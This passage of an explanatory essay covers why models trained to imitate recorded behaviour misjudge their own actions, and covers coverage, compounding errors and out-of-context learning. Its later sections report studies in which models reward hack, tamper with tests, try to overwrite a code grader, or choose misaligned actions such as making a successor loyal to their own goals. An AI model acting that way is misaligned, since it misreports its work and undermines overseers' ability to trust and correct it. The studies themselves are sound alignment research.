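Training the model on a million more random games would move its estimate for the first card closer to one third, the figure that makes it play badly. More of the trader's records would only strengthen its prediction that purchases lead to profits. A larger network would fit the same probabilities more exactly. Ortega and colleagues note that delusions can persist even if the data contain every possible sequence of actions and observations, because the expert's hidden knowledge affected how often each sequence occurred. More examples can reduce a different kind of error, caused by situations missing from the data.

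Delusions vanish if no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and their results. If the records included the trader's tips, and the model received a tip before each trade, it could buy before rises and sell before falls. It would then make the same forecast whether it observed a purchase or made one itself. Observations can also be rich enough to reveal the hidden fact indirectly, and Ortega and colleagues think that delusions would do little harm in many practical domains for this reason. Text varies in how much it reveals. A worked sum in a textbook contains what a reader needs to check it, but a sentence about the contents of somebody's fridge depends on a look inside, which the reader can't take.

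An expert who is available during training can also remove the delusion, by a method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The model chooses an action, and the expert then reveals what she would have done. Training moves the model's prediction toward the expert's choice, but the game continues from the model's own action. Since the model's actions in these games carry no information about the hidden fact, it learns not to treat them as evidence. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the live expert, because they don't show what she would have done after the model departed from the recorded action.

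Recent work on language models has found the same limit in on-policy self-distillation. In this method, a student model attempts a problem, and training moves its predictions toward those of a teacher, a second copy of the model that can also see the answer. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters recovered the correct answer from 77% of failed partial solutions, while the student recovered it from 37%. But the student does not see the answer, so under the training rule the paper analyses, the best it can do is match the teacher's average behaviour over all the answers the teacher might have seen. In the same way, the model that imitates the trader averages her purchases and sales, and so buys or sells with equal probability.

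*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a perfect teacher. The student's task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which every digit is the same. Before training, it picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher can see the last digit of the student's attempt and repeats it in every position, so it always succeeds. But the student cannot see that digit, so from its position the teacher's advice for each digit is equally likely to be zero or one. The student already chooses digits with those odds, so training changes nothing.

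A teacher that knows the answer can also set a misleading example for a student that doesn't. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, observes that such a teacher stops hesitating, although the student may have good reason to hesitate.

### Retraining on the agent's own actions

Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own actions and their real results can fix both failures. After the model has traded for a while, about half its purchases have lost money, so a model trained on the records of those trades learns that its purchases are profitable about half the time. This works even though the model still can't see the trader's information, as long as that information varies independently of the model's choices and the results come from the real market.

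The new records must include the failures. If a developer kept only the profitable trades, every purchase in the new data would still be followed by a profit, and the model would still be wrongly certain that buying leads to a profit.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. A player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, while the last five changed at random. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so they opened the lock directly. A model trained on their games could learn the first ten digits but not the last five. It also learned that a lock opens once an expert finishes flipping switches, so it predicted that its own guesses would work.

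The model was a small Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict actions from recorded games marked with their outcomes. The researchers measured its delusion by comparing the probability it gave to the lock being open with the correct probability. Retraining the model on its own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced this measure from 1.3863 to 0.1773, but the share of games in which it found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The expert games were still useful, because a model trained only on random play found the code in about 0.05% of games.

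To cure incoherence, the model should learn from the games that its own policy wins. In the three-cards game, the simulated agent wins every time it opens with a diamond and half the time it opens with a heart. Keeping only the winning games therefore doubles the odds of a diamond opening in each round of retraining. Douglas and colleagues do not work out this sequence, but it follows from their rule by simple arithmetic:

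| Policy | Odds of opening with diamond to heart | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on reward | 1:2 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1:1 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2:1 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4:1 | 9/10 |

At first, conditioning on reward makes diamond openings rarer, because it reflects how badly random players finish after them. Later rounds reflect how the agent itself finishes, so diamond openings become more common again.

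Douglas and colleagues prove that this process works in general under certain assumptions. Write π₀ for the original policy and let each new policy be the previous one conditioned on reward, πₖ(a | s) = pₖ₋₁(a | s, R = 1). For a game with a single move, Bayes' rule gives

πₖ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · p(R = 1 | a)ᵏ.

Each round multiplies an action's weight by its chance of reward, so all but the best actions eventually disappear. In a longer game, the last move improves this way whatever came before it. Once the later moves are nearly optimal, the chance of reward after each earlier move is close to the best a player could achieve from there, so the earlier moves improve in the same way. In the limit the policy is optimal, and conditioning on reward no longer changes it.

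The proof assumes a game of fixed length with finitely many states and actions, and a reward that arrives only at the end. It also assumes the original policy gives every action some probability in every state, because an action that is never taken can't appear in the winning games. Convergence may be slow. If one move wins 90% of the time and another 80%, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better move over the other by only 1.125, so ten rounds would raise even odds to a little over three to one.

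Douglas and colleagues also trained a Decision Transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play 10,000 games against an opponent who moved at random, and trained it again on those games. They then repeated the play and retraining. A win scored 1 and a draw 1/2. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round and 0.83 after the second. When it moved second, its average score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had moved first in all the retraining games.

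The scores rose as the theory predicts, but reduced incoherence may not be the reason, because practice against a random opponent could have improved the play in other ways. Douglas and colleagues estimated incoherence by measuring how much conditioning on victory changed the model's moves. For the first player, this measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The researchers had said in advance that incoherence need only shrink in the limit, so the result doesn't contradict them.

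### Evidence from language models

Douglas and colleagues left tests of full-scale language models to future work. The nearest later test of auto-suggestive delusion is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, from Google DeepMind. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with its earlier answer either visible or hidden. In most versions, they also gave it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

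In some trials the second prompt contained no advice, so the model had no new information. When its earlier answer was hidden, its confidence was too high by an average of only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing the answer raised the excess to 0.210. Simple copying does not explain this, because when the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model rejected it 74.5% of the time.

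The model's confidence rose as if its own guess were new evidence, as auto-suggestive delusion would predict. But the effect vanished when the researchers attributed the earlier answer to a different model. If Gemma took any stated answer as a sign that somebody had known the latitude, the source should not have mattered so much. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the result to a drive for self-consistency. Prediction could produce the same pattern, because people usually have private reasons for their answers and will repeat them, while a stranger's answer reveals little about those reasons. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

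Models also seem to overlook errors in their own text that they would catch elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same mistakes either as their own output or as someone else's. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), 14 open-source models without reasoning training had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. The models were able to find the errors, since adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake often prompted a correction. Delusion may be the cause, because a model that treats its earlier statement as settled would not re-examine it. *Self-Correction Bench* gives a simpler explanation, which is that the training data contain few examples of writers correcting themselves. If so, better-chosen training examples could fix the problem.

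To treat its own words as interventions, a model must at least be able to tell them from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found evidence that post-trained models can do this. Each of five such models spread its predictions less widely over possible next tokens when continuing its own responses than when continuing another model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this difference. In OLMo 3, which has published checkpoints from each stage of training, the difference appeared after training on chosen example replies, before any reinforcement learning. This kind of recognition therefore does not require retraining on the model's own actions.

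A model can recognise a sentence as its own and still give it the wrong weight. The models that Asvin G. and Lindsey studied became more certain after reading their own text, whereas an agent following the rule of Ortega and colleagues would not become more confident about the world just because it had produced text. The study did not test models in agent loops, where a model's own words alternate with file contents and tool output.

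A model's past actions can also be evidence of how competent the agent is. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, a model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers inserted false totals into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a clean record, but they also got worse as errors increased. A predictor would be expected to do this, because a person who has made many mistakes will probably make more. The researchers report a similar effect in the household game ALFWorld.

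Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The training may have directed the models toward success rather than continuing the pattern. Or the record may have influenced the models less because their earlier reasoning had been removed from it, so they worked out each turn afresh. The effect also shrank in models without this training when the researchers removed the earlier turns from the context.

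Earlier failures can harm a model's later attempts even when it reasons. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and the effect persisted even when the model had correctly identified the failure. Solving a hard problem after reading a bad solution may be harder than adding a number to a wrong total, because the bad solution also suggests a method.

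These experiments concern the influence of past actions, so they do not test predictor-policy incoherence directly. An experimenter could test it directly by training language models on players who open in the same way but finish with different levels of skill, then checking whether the models avoid openings they could have completed themselves.

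## How the number of examples limits learned behaviour

The trader's records and the three-card game mislead a predictor however much data it has. Real training data are also limited, so a model may have seen too few examples of an action to choose it when a task requires it. Researchers discuss this problem in terms of coverage. Training data cover a task if they include the actions the task needs reasonably often. A model covers the task if it gives those actions a substantial probability.

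### Rare actions

Suppose that one in every thousand written accounts of fetching milk mentions releasing a child lock on the fridge, and that a developer trains a model on 1,000 accounts picked at random. Each account leaves out the lock with probability 0.999, so the probability that all of them do is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With 3,000 accounts, the probability of having no example of a one-in-a-thousand action falls to about 0.05. So the developer needs about that many accounts to be fairly confident of having even one example, and one example is not much to learn from.

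If the lock never appeared, a model that simply counted actions would give "release the lock" a probability of zero, and no number of tries would produce it. A language model usually gives an unseen action some small probability, because it has learned about similar ones. If that probability is 0.001, the model will release the lock at least once in 1,000 independent tries with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

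Making many attempts helps only when each attempt takes little effort and does little harm, and there is a way to identify a correct one. A programmer can have a model write 1,000 versions of a short function and run each against a set of tests. A robot that tried 1,000 ways of opening a locked fridge would probably break the door before finding one that worked.

The check also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly passes 1% of failures, 1,000 tries will produce about one real success and ten false ones. Checking partway through a task can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. If a task requires two such rare actions, the model will complete both about once in a million tries. But if a check can confirm the first action before the model starts on the second, about 2,000 tries are enough on average.

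### The coverage profile

In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses from a model and keeps the one that scores highest on some test. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, asked what property of a trained model predicts whether this will work. Developers usually judge training by the average prediction loss, which is the average of log(1/q), where q is the probability that the model gave to each response in the data. Chen and colleagues proposed a different measure, the coverage profile:

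Cov_N = P( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data, and p and q are the response's probabilities under the data and the model. Cov_N is the probability that p is at least N times q, so lower is better. If a response has probability 1/2 in the data and 1/200 in the model, the ratio is 100, and the response counts as uncovered for every N up to 100.

The threshold N corresponds roughly to a number of tries, since a response with probability q takes about 1/q tries to appear. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_100 is at most one half, about 920 tries are enough to bring the model's success rate within Cov_100 + 0.01 of the success rate of the data's own responses. They also prove that for any model there is some task on which best-of-N sampling falls short of the data's success rate by at least half of Cov_2N.

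They compared the two measures on puzzles in which small language models had to find a path through a network of numbered points. Eight layers of four points lay between the start and the finish. Most points were dead ends, but two of the layers offered a choice between an odd and an even point, so each puzzle had four valid paths. The training data showed only one of these paths for each puzzle. In 90% of the puzzles, that path took odd points in odd layers and even points in even layers, and in the other 10% it did the opposite. A model could in principle tell the two kinds of puzzle apart from the prompt, but the calculation was too hard for it to learn.

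The model was first trained on an even mixture of puzzles, then on a 90/10 mixture. During the second stage, its prediction loss relative to the data fell steadily. Its coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model got worse at the rarer kind of puzzle as it got better at the common kind. For small N, the two measures predicted success about equally well, but for large N the coverage profile was the better predictor.

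Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model cannot tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, and follows the common rule in a fixed share of its tries and the rare rule in the rest:

| Share of tries using the common rule | Average loss | Success in one try | Success within ten tries | Cov_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 82% | 96.5% | 0.1 |

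The second model has the lower loss and is better for someone who gets only one try. With ten tries, the first model is better, because it solves the rare puzzles nearly as often as the common ones. The loss is an average over all the data, so it can fall as a model improves on common cases even if the model stops solving rare ones.

Average loss also depends on the length of the response. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used puzzles with 8, 16 or 24 layers, including some too difficult for the model to learn. The gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss grew in proportion to the length of the path, while coverage at the end of training stayed about the same. A puzzle the model cannot solve adds more loss if its path is longer, but it still counts as only one uncovered response.

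Cov_N is at most this gap divided by (log N − 1), but this limit is often useless. If the gap is 5, guaranteeing that Cov_N is below 0.1 takes an N of about 10²², far more tries than anyone could make. The actual coverage may be much better than the limit guarantees.

Training a model to predict text also tends to improve its coverage. For a class of models with d adjustable parameters, Chen and colleagues prove that the uncovered share shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples. They also show that it cannot shrink much faster, because a response too rare to appear in the data will probably stay uncovered. Such a response makes up only a small part of the total, but the owner of the fridge with the child lock needs it every time.

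Good coverage before post-training also matters for later stages, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model behaviour that its base model doesn't cover.

### How one slip leads to another

A long task requires many right choices in a row. If an agent chooses correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a slip with probability

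0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

This may be too pessimistic, because many mistakes do no lasting harm. For example, a robot that turns left instead of right can turn back. This may also be too optimistic, because one mistake can make the next more likely.

Behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce the actions in recorded trajectories, is especially prone to this problem because the recordings show only situations that the expert got into. If she always grips the milk carton firmly, no recording shows a spilled carton. A model that drops the carton then has no examples of what to do next. It is more likely to choose badly, and a bad choice takes it further from the situations in its training data.

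Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a model errs with probability ε in the situations that an expert visits, and that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the total cost J satisfies

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T is the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other is the number of later steps that a mistake can spoil. If ε is 0.001, the total loss can exceed the expert's by up to 10 on a 100-step task and by up to 40 on a 200-step task. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, these limits would be 0.1 and 0.2.

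The bound describes the worst case, but some tasks come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula from earlier work for a model that writes a sequence by predicting each item from the previous one. If the model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, the formula gives about 29 wrong items in a sequence of 100 when the model has to use its own previous item instead. After one error, every later item is wrong until a second error happens to correct the sequence.

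Tests on recordings can miss this problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) reports that practitioners have often found that a policy which takes its previous actions as input performs far worse in use than its error on unseen recordings suggests. For example, a driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so a model can predict most recorded braking by repeating the last action. But a model that drives this way may never start to brake. Language-model agents normally take their previous actions as input too.

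Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The developer trains a model on the expert's recordings.
2. The model carries out the task, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds her answers to the data, retrains the model on all of it, and returns to step 2.

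After enough rounds, the data include the spilled milk and what to do about it. Ross and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the extra cost of the best model produced this way is at most uTε, where ε is the lowest error rate any available policy achieves over all the situations collected, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can wipe the shelf and fetch another carton in a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T, the length of the task. If there is no other milk in the house, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

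DAgger resembles the counterfactual teaching of Ortega and colleagues, but its purpose is to supply examples of situations missing from the recordings. Both methods need an expert who can answer questions during training, which the people who wrote web text cannot do.

### Longer tasks and the number of recordings

The T² bound starts from a given error rate, but a developer is more likely to want to know how many recordings to collect. Combined with a standard estimate of how error falls with more data, the bound suggests that this number must grow with the square of the task's length, at least where every step can earn a reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that fewer recordings are enough under some conditions.

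The argument is about whole runs instead of single steps. Until the model first chooses differently from the expert, both have been in the same situations, so the model is still in the kind of situation it learned from. On average, the model therefore loses at most the total reward at stake multiplied by the probability that it ever departs from the expert. Training with the loss function used for language models keeps that probability low.

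Let R be the largest total reward for a run, n the number of recordings and |Π| the number of policies that the training process can choose from. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

This formula does not include the length of the task. With a million possible policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, about 1,400 recordings guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether a run has ten steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, R grows with the length, so the number of recordings must grow in proportion to the length, but not to its square.

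This result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it had to learn a separate policy for each step, the dependence on the square of the task's length would return. That dependence can also return if no policy available to the model matches the expert's, since even the best one will then make some errors at every stage of the task.

An expert whose choices vary in the same situation is harder to copy. In the worst case, with a reward at every step, the number of recordings again has to grow with the square of the length. The shortfall also shrinks more slowly, so halving it takes about four times as many recordings. No method improves on this in every case, even one that can question the expert as DAgger does. If no single action makes much difference to the final result, the number grows only in proportion to the length. People who write about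 fetching milk vary in how they do it, so the case of a varying expert may be closer to ordinary text.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to copy other networks at tasks such as making a simulated figure walk and playing the video game *Beamrider*. They varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the reward so that the maximum total stayed about the same. For a given number of recorded runs, the gap between the copy's reward and the original's did not grow noticeably with length. In *Beamrider* it shrank slightly, possibly because longer recordings contain more actions to learn from.

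In a third task, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and its errors did increase as the series got longer. The researchers put this down to the task becoming more complicated, because the model has to keep track of more open brackets. By contrast, walking for 500 steps takes no more skill than walking for 50. Many long tasks given to language-model agents are probably more like closing brackets than walking, since each step depends on what happened many steps earlier.

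DAgger can still be useful despite these results. Foster and colleagues construct a case in which the expert's complicated start is very hard to copy, but any mistake there is easy to correct at the next step. A model that learns only from recordings needs a huge number of them to copy the start. With DAgger, it can learn the correction from a few episodes without having to copy the start. Foster and colleagues think that questioning the expert probably helps in practice too, for reasons that current theory does not capture well.

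### What the theory assumes about text

The main results of Chen and colleagues and of Foster and colleagues assume that one of the models that training can choose from matches the source of the data exactly. For Foster and colleagues, this also means that the expert acts only on information the model receives, which rules out the trader with private tips. They could make an exact match possible in their experiments by giving the copy the same network design as the expert, but nobody can ensure this for text on the web, because the people who wrote it were often responding to things they did not write down.

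Chen and colleagues assume that the examples are independent. But popular passages appear many times on the web, so a thousand mentions of a child lock could come from only a few authors. Chen and colleagues also assume that the data contain good responses to the task at some minimum rate, and that users' prompts resemble those in the training data. Their analysis can therefore show that a model will inherit good coverage from its data, but not that a particular collection of text has good coverage.

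Cov_N is hard to measure because calculating it requires the true probability of each response in the data, which is normally unknown. Chen and colleagues could calculate it for their puzzles because they had written the rules that produced the paths. A developer can also calculate it when another language model wrote the training data and that model's probabilities are available. For human writing, the developer has to rely on indirect estimates.

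The coverage profile also treats each wording as a separate response. A model that strongly prefers "take out the milk" may fail to cover "get the milk from the fridge", although a robot would do the same thing in either case. For reasoning problems, Chen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of the final answer alone, and they leave measures based on meaning to future work. Without such a measure, it is unclear how many examples of a behaviour a corpus contains. A recipe for hot chocolate is partly an example of fetching milk, and a story about a man looking for beer may be too. The amount of detail in these texts separately limits what a model can learn from them.

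### New behaviour from familiar parts

A model that has read about fridges, and about locks on medicine cabinets, might combine the two to work out how to release a child lock on a fridge. The earlier calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the data either contain examples of releasing the lock or don't. If models can combine familiar parts in this way, counting examples of an exact behaviour will underestimate what they can do.

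Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested a demanding version of this idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They asked whether a model could learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments, and then discover something that was not in those records.

In their simplest test, five variables called A to E influenced one another in a pattern that changed from episode to episode. An expert first altered each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to choose the action that would make a given variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to copy records of these episodes. They chose the patterns so that D never influenced E in training, even indirectly.

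The network then chose its own actions in episodes where D had the strongest influence on E. It altered the variables one by one, detected the new connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far.

In a harder version with ten variables, a signal marked the five that mattered in each episode. The network learned to experiment only on those five, even when that group had never appeared in training.

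These records avoid the problem of the trader's private tips. The expert, a computer program, also starts without knowing the pattern, and it learns only from experiments in the record. A network that copies the experiments therefore gets the same kind of information and can learn how the expert's later choices depend on it.

The training data contained no examples of D influencing E, but in every episode the expert altered D and observed what happened to the other variables. The network trained on a very large number of episodes and never saw the same one twice. So the experiment shows that a model can do without examples of a particular fact if it has many examples of how to discover facts of that kind. It does not show that a model can learn the method of discovery from a few examples.

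Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. The task was to find out which feature of some objects (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. The model could change one feature of an object and see whether choosing that object then earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever earned the reward. In the test episode that followed, the third feature earned it.

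Chinchilla could solve these episodes when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning, but not when they included only the actions and results. Four examples were enough here because its training data included a lot of text about colours, shapes and experiments. The researchers had also picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so four untested examples might have worked less well.

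Even when a model can combine familiar steps, a new sequence of them can still be unlikely because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose a new task needs five familiar steps in an order the model has never seen. If the model gives each correct step a probability of 0.5, it will produce the whole sequence about once in 32 tries. If each probability is 0.1, it will succeed about once in 100,000 tries. More examples of the separate steps can raise these probabilities, even if none shows the full sequence. In an agent loop, the model can also sometimes correct a wrong step without starting again.

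Seeing the results of an experiment can likewise make a model more likely to take the right action. But the model must first come up with a useful experiment, and in these tests it had only a few to choose from. Lampinen and colleagues left open whether the result would hold in larger and less orderly systems. They expected models trained partly by acting to learn more reliable strategies than models trained only on records.

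## When reading about a behaviour is enough to produce it

The examples counted so far have been records of somebody doing something, but much writing about behaviour only describes it. The manual for a household robot may state that it always releases the child lock before opening the fridge, without recounting an occasion when it did. A model trained on the manual but on no such account may or may not release the lock when it acts as that robot.

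Researchers study this by training a model on descriptions of a behaviour, then testing it with a prompt that neither repeats the descriptions nor demonstrates the behaviour. They call this out-of-context learning, or out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to draw on its training instead of reading the information in the prompt. A user who wants a model to speak German can ask it to, but the model might also be influenced by the large amount of text in its training data about how AI systems behave, even though nobody wrote that text as an instruction.

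### Acting as an invented chatbot

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and trained base models on descriptions of them. Pangolin answered every question in German, Aardvark replied to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Raccoon replied to an adjective with its opposite. After training, a test prompt named one of the chatbots and asked a question, and the model had to reply as that chatbot without writing out any reasoning first.

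Training the models on a single sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, did not work. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, replied correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, which added lines like "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" to the training data, accuracy rose to 17%.

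In other runs, Berglund and colleagues added demonstrations by three further chatbots, whose tasks did not appear in the test. These demonstrations did not help when every description was a copy. Once paraphrases replaced a tenth of the copies, the model did better than it had before training. Counting how often a fact appears in the training data can therefore greatly overstate how well a model has learned to use it. Berglund and colleagues do not settle why rewording matters so much. One possibility is that a model can predict the 300th copy of a sentence by memorizing its words, whereas storing the shared fact makes 300 different wordings easier to predict.

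Accuracy also rose with model size. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked about them in new ways, so their weakness was in acting on what they recalled. Combining facts from two documents was harder still. When the prompt identified Pangolin only as the assistant made by a company called Latent, the model needed one document to link Latent to Pangolin and another to learn that Pangolin answers in German. The best score on this version was 9%.

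These scores are low, and a model could average 17% over seven tasks by doing one almost perfectly and rarely succeeding at the others. GPT-3's earlier training had also covered these tasks. It could already use German, for example, so reading about Pangolin taught it at most when to do so.

That can still matter a good deal if the model is then trained by reward. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews as Pangolin. A reply earned up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for being in German, but the prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model that had not read about Pangolin never found the bonus, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. After 500 training steps, a model that had read the descriptions replied in German 88% of the time and earned about 9.2.

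Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model produces at least occasionally. The descriptions made German replies common enough for the reward to reinforce them. In that sense, they improved the model's coverage without supplying an example. Afterwards, the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

### Documents about cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether descriptions also affect a model's honesty, and not only simple habits such as answering in German. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, for example by tampering with a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

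They had a language model write two sets of documents about a fictional version of Claude. One set (149.9 million tokens) described a Claude that always cheats in this way when it gets the chance, and the other (92.3 million tokens) described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations. The researchers trained base models on one set or the other for three passes, then gave them tasks that invited some cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. The prompts included only examples of good behaviour.

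In the largest of a series of models, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents about an honest one. In a separate model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the cheating documents and fell to 2.9% with the honest ones. However, one model in the series did not reward hack more after training on the cheating documents, and another did not reward hack less after training on the honest ones.

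Training on the documents about cheating roughly doubled how often the largest model cheated. But the documents described a Claude that cheats at every opportunity, while the model cheated on about one in eleven tasks, by a measure that could also count some harmless replies as cheating. So the model did not simply adopt the behaviour described.

The largest model's reasoning changed more than its actions. The share of replies in which it reasoned about maximizing its reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. That share also rose to 2.2% after training on the documents about an honest Claude, some of which discussed reward to explain that honesty is the best way to earn it. So part of the effect came from the documents' topic rather than their claims about Claude.

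Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models several kinds of post-training. After light post-training that rewarded only the correct format, the model that had read about cheating tried to overwrite the function that graded its code in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. A model that had read neither set tried in 0.02% of cases. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to about zero and removed nearly all the increase in deception. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, although some were too small to distinguish from chance. Supervised training on chosen replies removed more of the effect than reinforcement learning did, probably because reinforcement learning uses replies the model generates itself.

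A tendency that seems to have disappeared may come back. In one test, all the models showed little sign of reasoning about reward after supervised training. The researchers then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, and those that had earlier read about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Hu and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

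### Adding stories about AI to the training data

At the end of pretraining, Hu and colleagues trained their models only on documents about one topic, which would exaggerate the effect such text has in an ordinary collection. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from the start on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most of this text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted.

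They tested the models on short descriptions of a situation, each followed by two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not those in another 1,503, which came from textbooks. The base models chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that goes against what the developers intend, at these rates:

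| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% after the stories of misbehaving AI could partly be due to the model answering more randomly. The fall to 9% after the stories of well-behaved AI is much harder to explain that way, and those stories had a similar effect on questions that no document covered. Still, each covered question had about 2,800 documents on average, and these narrated an AI's choice and its reasons, so they were closer to examples than the bare descriptions of Pangolin were.

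Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between replies. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also chose it less often than the model trained on ordinary data. This may be because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model represents clearly.

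Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of the synthetic documents by adding them only near the end of base training, which took a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout. After post-training, a model that received them in the last 1% of its base training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model that received them throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes starting earlier, by adding value-aligned reflections, written in the first person, to about 10% of pretraining documents, on the theory that values present from the start may last longer.

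The models were too small to use tools or carry out long tasks, and Tice and colleagues write that their "metrics reflect propensities rather than execution."

### Larger models and realistic tasks

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models from 2025. The researchers trained the model on about 340 million tokens from Tice and colleagues' documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, but gave it no safety training.

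On the two-option questions, the documents changed the model's answers in the expected directions, but by less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, stories of good and bad AI mostly had similar effects, and both kinds left the model behaving as well as or better than one that had read neither. When the model acted as an agent, for example on coding problems it could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked mainly by making questions of good conduct more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the story behaved well or badly.

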